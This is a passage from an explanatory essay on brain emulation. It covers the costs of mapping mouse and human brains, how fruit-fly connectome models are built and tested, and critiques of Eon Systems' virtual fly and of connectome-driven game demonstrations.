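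That still leaves a lot of work. Google Research later added artificial neurons to the training data, which reduced errors by 4.4 percent and would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the errors, the total before this improvement was 157/0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. A second figure supports this estimate. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take 6.5 million hours, or about 3,300 working years. Because the two totals are close, 67,200 cubic microns seems to be the volume a person can check in an hour with PATHFINDER's help.

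As of June 2026, proofreading was still the rate-limiting step, according to Brown, Farkas and colleagues in *ConnectomeBench2* (2026). They released over 716,000 expert corrections from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, which others can use to train and test software to replace human proofreaders. Many experts expect software to take over nearly all proofreading soon.

### What researchers have mapped by October 2026

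The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 16 years of manual tracing, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. Larger maps were not possible until tracing was automated.

| Animal and region | Neurons | State |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | complete in 1986; nine more worms since |
| Female fly, brain | 139,255 | complete, 2024 |
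| Female fly, brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 | complete, June 2026 |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | over 166,000 | complete, September 2026 |
| Zebrafish larva, brain | about 100,000 | traced by software; proofreading unfinished |
| Mouse cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 1,500 traced comprehensively | partly proofread |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | few fully checked | open for others to proofread |

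SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* explains that the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, controls the legs and wings. A model that includes it therefore has a much better chance of moving a virtual body realistically. With complete maps of both sexes, researchers can also begin to measure how much wiring varies between individuals. Reported synapse totals differ, however. Januszewski and Jain count 125 million connections in the male fly, while IBTimes Australia reports more than 300 million.

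Among vertebrates, zebrafish are the closest to having a complete map of their brain wiring. Google has released a preliminary dataset that combines brain activity and wiring from a single larva, but in September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

A complete map of the mouse brain is much further off. A project in *BRAIN CONNECTS*, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, including the hippocampal formation, a region important for memory. The images may exceed tens of petabytes, and the whole brain is 50 times larger than the volume to be imaged. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) nevertheless judge in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* that a complete mouse map might be within reach in the near future.

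### Why estimates for a mouse differ so much

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated that mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes would take up to 17 years and cost 200 to 300 million dollars for imaging and 7 to 21 billion dollars for proofreading. E11 Bio (2024) adapts these figures and adds 400 million dollars a year for two years of aligning and tracing the images. In January 2026 Schons put the cost of a complete map at about 100 million dollars over about five years.

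Nearly all of the fall in cost comes from proofreading. Schons relies on three advances: expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. PATHFINDER alone would not bring the cost within Schons's budget. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts manual proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, which at a total of 7 billion dollars is 70,000 dollars per person-year. At that rate, the 3,600 person-years left after PATHFINDER would cost about 250 million dollars, more than twice the budget.

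If barcodes cut the remaining work another eightfold, it would cost about 30 million and fit. But Google's developers tested PATHFINDER on electron microscope images, and E11 Bio tested barcodes on expanded tissue without PATHFINDER. Payne and colleagues mention combining barcodes with methods that judge a neuron's overall shape, but only as future work. Until someone tries it, nobody knows whether the two gains multiply or the methods mostly fix the same errors.

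Imaging also has to become cheaper. At LICONN's speed, about 65 light microscopes could scan a mouse brain in five years. They would cost about $20 million, at roughly $300,000 each. But reading barcodes takes repeated scans, and doing seven scans at that resolution in the same time would require about 450 microscopes, costing over $130 million. Coarser scans would be quicker but might miss the thinnest fibres.

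The estimate of 100 million dollars is therefore possible but optimistic. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons gives "low hundreds of millions" for a first map of a mouse brain and tens of millions for each later one. Both figures assume that proofreading is almost fully automatic.

Mapping small brains is already affordable. At about 100 dollars per neuron, mapping a fly brain costs around 14 million dollars, and Schons expects automatic proofreading to reduce this to a few hundred thousand dollars.

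### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has 2,300 to 3,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Wellcome's plan for the mouse takes 100 microscope-years, so a human brain would take 230,000 to 340,000, or 23,000 to 34,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. At its tested speed, LICONN would take 740,000 to 1.1 million microscope-years, though on much cheaper instruments.

The images would fill 1.1 to 1.7 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). That is at least 400,000 times the 2.7 petabytes needed to hold the state of the synapses in a running model. A project could delete images as soon as the software had traced them, but nobody could then use them to correct a split or a merge.

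Schons multiplies his mouse estimates by 1,000, which gives about 100 billion dollars for a first human map and tens of billions for each one after that. The factor roughly matches the difference in the number of neurons, but imaging and storage depend on volume, so their costs would rise two or three times more than he allows. He budgets only tens of billions of dollars for an entire first human emulation, including the map, by the late 2040s. Microscopes and storage would have to become much cheaper before then, and he warns that the cost could easily be ten times higher. A team could avoid the scan by growing a brain in simulation from rules of development, but that brain would not have any particular person's wiring.

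## Turning a wiring map into a working model

To run a connectome as a model, modellers need an equation for every neuron and a strength for every synapse, and the map contains neither. They can guess the missing values, borrow them from earlier experiments, or adjust them until the model does something the brain does. Fruit fly models predict a good deal even with crude guesses. The rules for how synapses change are much harder to obtain, so most brain models cannot learn.

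### What the map leaves out

A connectome does not contain

- the strength of each synapse, meaning how far one spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage;
- the delay between a spike and its effect;
- the electrical properties of each neuron, such as its threshold and how fast its charge leaks away;
- the neuromodulators present and what they do to each cell;
- the rules by which synapses change with experience.

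Modellers estimate some of these from the images. They usually treat the number of synapses as a measure of strength, so a connection with twenty synapses has twice the effect of one with ten. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, warns that the true relation is probably not linear. Whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets depends largely on its neurotransmitter. Software predicts the neurotransmitter from the appearance of the neuron's synapses, and any mistakes carry over into the simulation. The review describes the result as "a twin of the wiring", run in a single state under assumed rules.

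Recording a living brain could supply the missing values indirectly, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect mapping to advance faster than recording. They think researchers will have complete wiring maps of larger brains but recordings from only a small share of the cells.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The Berkeley fly model mentioned earlier was a test of how much the wiring can predict with almost no fitting. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave the same integrate-and-fire equations to all 127,400 neurons in the version of the map they used:

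dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T
dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is a neuron's voltage, V_rest its resting value of −52 millivolts, and g the combined input from other neurons. The membrane responds with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron fires, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds and then adds an amount w to the input g of each neuron it connects to:

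w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is +1 if the sending neuron excites its targets and −1 if it inhibits them. A neuron fires when it reaches −45 millivolts, then returns to −52 millivolts and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds.

All these values came from earlier work on flies except 0.275, the model's only free parameter. The team chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make the feeding neuron MN9 fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. By the equations above, a spike through one synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by at most 0.04 millivolts, because most of the input fades before the membrane has responded. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so about 160 excitatory synapses must act at the same time to make it fire.

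No neuron in the model fires until the user stimulates one or more neurons. In 30 runs of one simulated second each, the team made chosen sensory neurons fire at random moments at a set average rate and recorded which other neurons fired. A run took about five minutes on a single processor thread.

Most of the experiments concerned feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. In the model, sugar-sensing neurons activated 45 neurons when they fired 10 times a second and 455 when they fired 200 times a second. At the standard rate of 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When the team randomly shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the response depended on the fly's actual wiring.

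The results that the team did not already know are more impressive. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. In the model, however, these neurons suppressed MN9, though they could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong. The team then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies and saw both effects.

In a test on grooming, a simulation of the fly brain predicted a neuron's response better than synapse counts alone would have. Two groups of touch-sensing neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Those counts suggest that both groups should activate it, but in the model only the group with 103 synapses did so strongly, and recordings from living flies showed the same result. The other group also excites three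 neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. When the team silenced those three in the model, the grooming neuron responded to that group too.

The model's failures have identifiable causes. In a living fly, a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, probably by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea because it does not include neuropeptides, a class of slow chemical signals. When the team disabled a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, Usnea stopped working in living flies.

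### What the 95 percent measures

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91 percent matched. Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, later announced a virtual fly built on the model. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* gives a higher figure, 95 percent, for the model's accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, and Futurism repeated it.

It probably comes from one large experiment in the 2024 paper. The team switched on 106 cell types one at a time, in the model and in living flies, and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis.

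| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But 92 of the types had no effect in living flies, so always answering "no" would have scored 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that did have an effect and raised only one false alarm, which is more informative than the overall score. That is a good result for a model with one fitted number, but it covers a single movement and doesn't indicate how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. Without this experiment, the share of correct predictions falls to 84 percent.

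The team also varied its assumptions. When it raised the 0.275 by 30 percent, 88 percent of the predictions were correct, and when it lowered the value by 30 percent, 85 percent were. Changing the sign of glutamate, a common neurotransmitter, hurt the predictions more. Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. When the team made it excitatory, false alarms in the large experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. For these tests, then, correct signs mattered more than correct strengths. Most of the tests check only whether a neuron responds or matters, and the model can get that right despite large errors in strength. Shiu and colleagues do not trust the model's absolute firing rates.

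### Fitting a model to a task

Neurons differ from one another, and one way to find their properties is to train the model. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. All neurons of a type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million for a network without the wiring map.

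The team fed video clips to the model's light-sensing cells and trained the network to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small decoding network computed this estimate from the activity of the modelled neurons at a single instant, so it could not detect motion by itself. The modelled fly circuit had to compare earlier and later images. The training program, which used no recordings from neurons, repeatedly adjusted each of the 734 numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the error.

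Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model and compared them with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more to brightening and others to darkening. The median prediction of the 50 versions was right for all 32 cell types whose preference experimenters had established, and the version that did best at the task was right for 30. The models also identified the two families of neurons that flies are known to use to detect motion.

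With random values in place of trained ones, the model still accurately predicted whether cells preferred brightening or darkening, but made poor predictions about the direction of motion. As in the feeding model, the connections and their signs were enough to predict a simple property. Predictions about direction also required suitable values for each cell type. When the team merged all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another, the trained models did about as badly as those with random values. Models with identical neurons, like Shiu's, may therefore work only for coarse questions.

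This method requires a task that the circuit is known to perform. Motion detection is a reasonable guess for this part of the eye's circuitry, but nobody can specify the task of a whole human brain. A builder could still pick a task to train on, such as solving scientific problems, but the result would be an ordinary trained network with an unusual layout. Its abilities would come at least as much from the training data as from the person whose brain was mapped.

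### Different circuits with the same output

The 50 visual models had the same wiring and did almost equally well at the task, but a neuron type called T4c did not respond the same way in all of them. In living flies, T4c responds to upward motion. One group of models reproduced this, with an average task error of 5.297. In a second group, T4c responded to downward motion, and the error was 5.316, less than half a percent higher. In a third, T4c had no preferred direction, and the error was 5.357.

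Circuits with different connection strengths can produce identical spikes. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B, and a microscope detects only their spikes. In one version of the circuit, each spike from A raises B's voltage by 4 millivolts, and B fires at 7 millivolts above rest. In another, each spike raises it by 8 millivolts, and B fires at 14. In both versions, a single spike from A never makes B fire, but two in quick succession always do. Because every voltage in the second version is double that in the first, B's spikes will match for any pattern of spikes from A, however long the recording.

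The two versions respond differently to further changes. If an experimenter injects current that raises B's voltage by 10 millivolts, B fires in the first version but not in the second. If learning adds 3 millivolts to the effect of each spike, a single spike from A raises B's voltage by 7 millivolts in the first version, which is enough to make B fire, and by 11 in the second, which is not. A builder who planned to alter the model or let it learn would need to know which version was right.

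In real circuits, one mechanism can mimic another in more complicated ways. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) describes a four-neuron circuit in which inhibition from an unrecorded neuron has much the same effect on the recorded pair as a neuron's own recovery period after a spike. A connectome would reveal the unrecorded neuron but not differences inside the cells. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) reports that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation and then respond unpredictably to the same disturbance.

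In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar study when a connectome is enough to determine a network's activity. One artificial network, the teacher, stands in for a brain. They train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's activity, giving it the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties. They find that the wiring is often not enough, even when the networks perform a specific task, but that recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity.

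The size of that subset is critical for large brains. According to *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025), it depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, not on the number of neurons. If 100,000 neurons mostly followed 20 shared patterns, the number of neurons that had to be recorded would depend on the 20. That would make mammal brains easier to model, but the evidence so far comes from artificial networks and two fly circuits. A human brain working on many different problems may have far more patterns than either.

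Sparse wiring also helps. Lappalainen and colleagues repeated their method on artificial networks whose true activity they knew. The fitted model's activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the true activity when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but only 0.38 when 80 percent did. When they also supplied rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparse, which favours the method: a fly neuron may connect to hundreds of others out of about 140,000. The improvement from rough estimates also suggests that molecular imaging would be worth its cost even if it gave only approximate strengths.

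Where recordings exist, modellers can fit to them directly. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 67,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex on brief responses to moving stripes, which took about 6.5 hours on one graphics processor. The trained model also matched responses to new contrasts and to natural scenes. This is reassuring, but it does not guarantee that the model would respond correctly to direct interference. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* finds that models fitted to recordings from mice differ greatly in how well they predict the effect of switching neurons on or off with light.

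The two-neuron example suggests fitting the model from the start to experiments that interfere with neurons. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a way to do this in flies. It uses the connectome as a starting guess and estimates how strongly one neuron affects another, even when unrecorded neurons influence both. The same analysis indicates that the fly's brain works largely as small, independent groups of neurons, which researchers could study separately. Its predictions still need experimental tests.

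### Learning, from milliseconds to weeks

All the values discussed so far describe how a brain responds in the short term. Plasticity is harder to model, and researchers know less about its slower forms.

| Timescale | What changes | What modellers have |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | voltages and spikes | well-tested equations |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | synapses that weaken or strengthen briefly with use | standard models, such as Tsodyks-Markram |
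| Minutes to hours | lasting changes in synaptic strength | rules fitted to laboratory experiments |
| Days to weeks | synapses that form or disappear | little data |

The spike-order rule mentioned earlier strengthens a synapse if the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sender fires afterwards:

Δw = +A₁ · e^(−Δt/τ₁)  (sender first)
Δw = −A₂ · e^(−Δt/τ₂)  (receiver first)

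With a τ₁ of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces about 61 percent of the maximum increase. The four constants can differ between kinds of synapse, and at many synapses the change also depends on a neuromodulator such as dopamine. Experimenters obtained such rules by making neurons fire in artificial patterns, and it is unclear whether the rules hold for the irregular activity of a living brain. Lasting memories also require the cell to make new proteins over hours and days. Sleep and stress affect this process, which the equations leave out.

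Small errors in a learning rule can accumulate. If a rule wrongly strengthened a synapse by 0.1 percent a minute, after a day the synapse would be more than four times as strong as it should be. Living brains have slower processes that counteract such drift, but a modeller would have to model those accurately too.

The mapping methods described earlier cannot supply the missing rules because they capture each synapse only once, in dead tissue. The image shows how large the synapse was at that moment, not whether it was growing or shrinking. Researchers can compare animals killed at different times after training, but this shows average differences between brains, not how any one synapse changed. They can also follow some synapses in a living animal for days under a microscope, though only in small regions and at much lower resolution. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but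 their activity may differ from that of neurons in a brain.

For these reasons, most brain models have fixed synaptic weights. The weights in Shiu's model never change. Training adjusts the weights in Lappalainen's model by a mathematical procedure unrelated to how a fly learns, and they stay fixed afterwards.

A copied scientist who formed no lasting memories could not do sustained research, which is a serious obstacle to the proposal. The copy could keep notes, and language models with fixed weights can make some progress by rereading earlier text. But rereading notes on a new technique does not build the skill that comes from months of practice, so the copy would start each day with the abilities it had when it was scanned.

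The builders could instead install a learning method of their own, such as the one Lappalainen and colleagues used for training. The system could then learn, but training could overwrite the knowledge that made the brain worth copying. This risk matters less if they copied a fly's brain and wanted only its layout.

### Measuring the learning rules once

On a more hopeful view, people differ mainly in how their neurons are wired, and much less in the chemistry by which synapses change. If so, researchers could measure the learning rules once for each type of neuron and reuse them in every emulation.

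Each measurement would begin with growing a neuron of a known type. A machine would stimulate it in a chosen pattern, fix it after a set time and record its molecules. One rough costing, which its author worked out with the help of an AI model, puts this at 30 to 100 dollars per measurement, and gives the following totals for a programme lasting about a year:

| Measurements | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
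| 1 million | $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |

Even the largest total is at most a tenth of the $100 billion that Schons estimates a first map of a human brain would cost. More money would not remove every delay, because neurons grown from stem cells take one to three months to mature.

Researchers could also simulate the molecules of a single synapse and derive the rule from the result. Calculated the same way, each simulation would cost $20,000 to $2 million with present methods, assuming that programmers adapt the software to graphics processors. Each might replace 10 to 100 experiments, because a simulation records every moment, while an experiment destroys the cell and captures only one moment. Experiments would still be cheaper in most cases, although better algorithms could reverse this.

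All these figures are uncertain because nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. If a brain had 1,000 types of neuron, a million measurements would allow 1,000 for each type. But if the learning rule depended on both the sending and the receiving type, there would be a million combinations and only one measurement for each, leaving none to test different timings or neuromodulators. Genes also affect how learning works, as the COMT example showed, so some rules might need new measurements for each person. An average rule might still let a copied brain learn, even if it did not learn quite as the original person did. That could be enough for a builder who wants a capable researcher rather than a particular individual, provided the errors did not accumulate until the copy stopped working.

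## Testing whether the model behaves like the animal

Once a brain model runs, its builders need to find out whether it behaves like the animal, and whether it does so because of the wiring they copied. The field has no standard criteria for judging this, which Zanichelli and colleagues count among its main problems. They want tests to cover behaviour in a body and responses to interference, as well as how well the model predicts activity.

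The table lists four kinds of test from weakest to strongest. For each, it gives a way a bad model can pass and the control comparison that would expose it.

| Test | How a bad model can pass | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Predict brain activity that the modellers kept back from fitting | Activity repeats, so averages predict it well | Simple averages; models in which neurons do not affect each other |
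| Predict what happens when experimenters silence or excite neurons | Most neurons have no effect on a given behaviour | Always answering "no effect"; shuffled wiring |
| Drive a body in a closed loop | Software between the brain and the body does the work | Shuffled wiring; a simple script in place of the brain |
| Learn as the animal learns | An outside training program does the learning | Frozen synapses; reward or punishment at unrelated times |

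In a shuffled-wiring control, the modellers rearrange the connections at random and repeat the test. If the model does just as well, the copied wiring did not produce the result. The control takes very little work compared with mapping a brain, but neither of the two best-known virtual flies of 2026 came with one.

### Predicting brain activity

*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) is a large public test of this kind that uses a zebrafish larva. The team recorded 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours under nine visual conditions, such as flashes and drifting stripes. The microscope took a reading every 0.9 seconds. A model receives either 4 or 256 consecutive readings, about four seconds or four minutes, and has to predict the next 32, about half a minute. The team divided the data from eight conditions between training, choosing between models and the final test, and kept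 the ninth condition entirely for the test.

The score is the average gap between predicted and recorded activity across all N neurons:

error = (1/N) · Σ |predicted − recorded|

A low error can be misleading because the error depends on how many neurons are active. If activity rose by one unit in 5 percent of the neurons and stayed at zero in the rest, a model that predicted no activity would have an error of only 0.05. Lueckmann and colleagues therefore compared the models with two baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average. The other predicts each neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus.

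The trained models mostly beat both baselines, but with four readings as input, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the half minute. The models did better with 256 readings, but a network called Time-Mix, which predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past, did about as well as networks that could combine information from many neurons. A model in which no neuron affects any other is not a copy of a brain, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model copies a brain.

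None of these models used the fish's wiring. Once the connectome of the same fish is ready, modellers could add it and see whether predictions improve, then shuffle it and see whether the improvement disappears. They should also test the models on unfamiliar conditions. A model called TiDE did badly on the ninth condition because it relied on information about the stimuli, and the stimuli in that condition were new.

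Even a perfect model would make some errors, because brain activity is partly random. Lueckmann and colleagues note that nobody knows how large this minimum error is. The benchmark can therefore rank models, but it can't show how close the best one is to a perfect model of the fish.

### Silencing and exciting neurons

Interfering with neurons is a harder test because it breaks the patterns a model may have learned. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together because a third neuron, C, drives both. A model in which A drives B will still predict ordinary recordings well. But if an experimenter silences A, B keeps firing in the animal and stops in the model.

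The proboscis experiment by Shiu and colleagues was a test of this kind. Their fly model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that had an effect. With so few types, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 88 percent, if those types were a random sample. Testing more cell types that have no effect would not narrow that range.

The model also passed a shuffled-wiring control: the feeding neuron MN9 almost never fired when the wiring was shuffled. The strength of such evidence depends on the kind of shuffle. The crudest kind gives every connection a random target, which destroys the circuit but also changes how many inputs each neuron has. MN9 might then fire more in the real network merely because it normally receives unusually many inputs.

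A stricter shuffle takes two connections, A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets to make A→D and C→B. After many such swaps, little of the original wiring remains, but every neuron has as many incoming and outgoing connections as before. An even stricter version allows a swap only if A and C share a cell type and B and D share a cell type, which also preserves the number of connections between each pair of types. If the model still works after this shuffle, a table of how cell types connect might be enough to build it, and would be much cheaper to produce than a map of an individual brain.

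The shuffled network should also be tuned separately, by the same procedure as the real one. Shiu and colleagues tuned their model with the real wiring, so a shuffled network that keeps their setting is at a disadvantage.

### Why there is still no faithful worm

*C. elegans* is harder to copy than one would expect of an animal with only 302 neurons, all of them mapped since 1986. The map, like any other, leaves out the strengths of the connections, and errors in strength matter more in a worm because most of its neurons pass on graded signals. An error in a graded signal carries straight through to the next cell, whereas a spiking neuron's threshold can hide a small one.

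Recordings have not filled the gap. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best ones capture about half of the worm's neurons at once. If those neurons were chosen at random, only about a quarter of the connections would link two recorded neurons.

The worm's small number of neurons also limits how much a modeller can learn about other neurons by measuring one. Anatomists sort its 302 neurons into 118 types, an average of fewer than three per type. In the fly visual model described earlier, more than 700 neurons per type could share the same properties.

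*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes BAAIWorm, one of the most complete attempts so far. BAAIWorm connects detailed multi-compartment neurons to a soft virtual body in a three-dimensional environment. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive substance, as real worms do. This is a closed-loop result, but it covers only one kind of behaviour, and Asterisk's standard for a simulated worm, described earlier, requires a wider range. The team used recordings of worm neurons to build the model, so its resemblance to those recordings is not independent evidence.

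### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In a closed loop, the model's output moves a body, and the movement changes what the model senses next. Small errors can build up, so the test is demanding in principle. But a wiring map of the brain alone does not specify how to move a leg, so builders add software to do that, and the software can hide the brain model's errors.

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to clean itself and eating. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how it works. The team connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints, and repeated four steps every 15 milliseconds:

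1. Events in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activate chosen sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain and converts their activity into instructions for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

The connectome therefore produced only part of each behaviour.

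| Behaviour | What the brain model did | What other software did |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activated neurons for forward speed and turning | Moved and coordinated the six legs |
| Grooming | Passed a signal from touch neurons to grooming neurons | Made the grooming movements |
| Feeding | Passed a signal from sugar-sensing neurons to MN9 | Moved the proboscis |
| Seeing | Received activity from a separate visual model | Calculated that activity, which had little effect on behaviour |

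Eon Systems' engineers adapted walking controllers already trained to imitate real flies. They used only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, and set by hand how strongly each of these affected the body. The company describes the activity in the visual system as "decorative" and warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

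The publicity was less careful. Futurism quotes cofounder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", not an animation. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy". That figure is probably the share of correct predictions in the 2024 paper, whose model had no body. The technical post gives no accuracy figure for the virtual fly.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a short script could replace the connectome. The script would tell the fly to groom if it was dusty, feed if it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward, and the video would look much the same. The developers of NeuroMechFly had already published a video of similar behaviour without using a connectome. The post also points out that Eon left out about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, which turn commands into leg movements in a real fly. A newer wiring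 study suggests this omission is serious. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* reports that a fly's behaviour seems to come largely from local loops within parts of the body, with only some guidance from further away.

Some of the criticism came from people close to the company. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, says in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the fly visual model, says any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly.

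Andregg replied that there are different levels of uploading. But according to the LessWrong post, Shiu's model was already a partial upload by this standard before Eon used it. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded more and told The Transmitter that the fly is "not a full blown copy". He would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model, and the second name seems fair.

Shuffling the wiring of Eon's fly would not settle the dispute. The shuffled fly would probably stop eating, as the control on Shiu's model suggests, but that would not answer the objection that these behaviours are simple enough for a short script to produce without a brain model. A stronger demonstration would include behaviour that such a script could not produce. For example, the team could silence particular neurons in the model and compare the resulting changes in the simulated fly's route with those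 in real flies.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

A few weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington released a virtual fly that was deliberately wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. The journal eLife published the study with its reviews in August.

The fly body has 148 sensors that report the positions and movements of its legs and body. The team mixed their signals at random and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network called a decoder turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The team kept the worm's connections fixed and trained the decoder by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, scores them and adjusts the network to raise the score. The score depended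 on how closely the legs' movements followed those of real walking flies.

The result walked realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. Worms have no legs, so the worm's connectome cannot have contained instructions for walking. Brunton and colleagues conclude that the decoder learned everything and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

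They did not test that claim, and one reviewer asked them to replace the worm connectome with a random network or shuffle its connections. Another noted that a worm also moves by rhythmic bending, so its circuits might contain rhythms that help with walking. For a similar reason, a third doubted that the model was scientifically meaningless, and suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. The same reviewer asked how the team could have recognised a useless model if they had not built it to be useless. eLife's editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analysis.

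These reservations limit what we can conclude about worms from the study, but its warning about virtual animals still holds. The random-network control would also show whether a model is useless. A simpler control would remove the worm neurons and send the mixed sensor signals straight to the decoder. Those neurons were strongly rhythmic mainly because the moving legs were driving them, so the decoder may have been using little more than information about the legs. Trained networks can control a virtual body without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

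Weak evidence suggests that real wiring can help with such training. The blogger jaehee831 describes FlyGM, a controller from March 2026 that uses the fly's connectome as the layout of a trainable network, and reports that it controlled a virtual body better than random layouts. Such comparisons can mislead if the random networks also differ in starting weights or the number of connections per neuron. Even in a fair comparison, a better result would show only that the fly's layout is useful for control. That matters to someone who wants an efficient network, but it does not make the network behave like a fly.

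### Fly connectomes and video games

Januszewski and Jain announced the male fly's connectome on 3 September 2026, and within days programmers were posting videos of models built from it playing games. The best-known project used the shooting game Doom. According to TechSpot, the software engineer Alex Wormuth converted each frame of the game into stimulation of the model's sensory neurons and converted the resulting activity into game controls. When the player took damage, the program stimulated two dopamine-releasing neurons, which was supposed to teach the model to avoid damage.

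Other programmers connected the map to Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes a version of Super Mario 64 in which Mario hops around and runs into walls. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes a simulated fly that one user trained to do the "Y.M.C.A." poses in response to four tones. One project's author wrote that an AI model had produced all of the project's code.

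In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault concludes that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model had trained heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what was on the screen. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects, where programmers had trained a flexible network on top of the connectome or had adjusted the connectome itself with the methods used for ordinary neural networks.

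The digital sphinx has the same weakness, since a flexible enough trainable part can make almost any rich network produce the desired output. For a game, the programmer can easily run control tests by switching to a new song or level, blanking the screen, or shuffling the wiring and retraining for the same length of time. If the score barely changes when the screen goes blank, the model was not playing the game in any useful sense.

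### Learning as the animal learns

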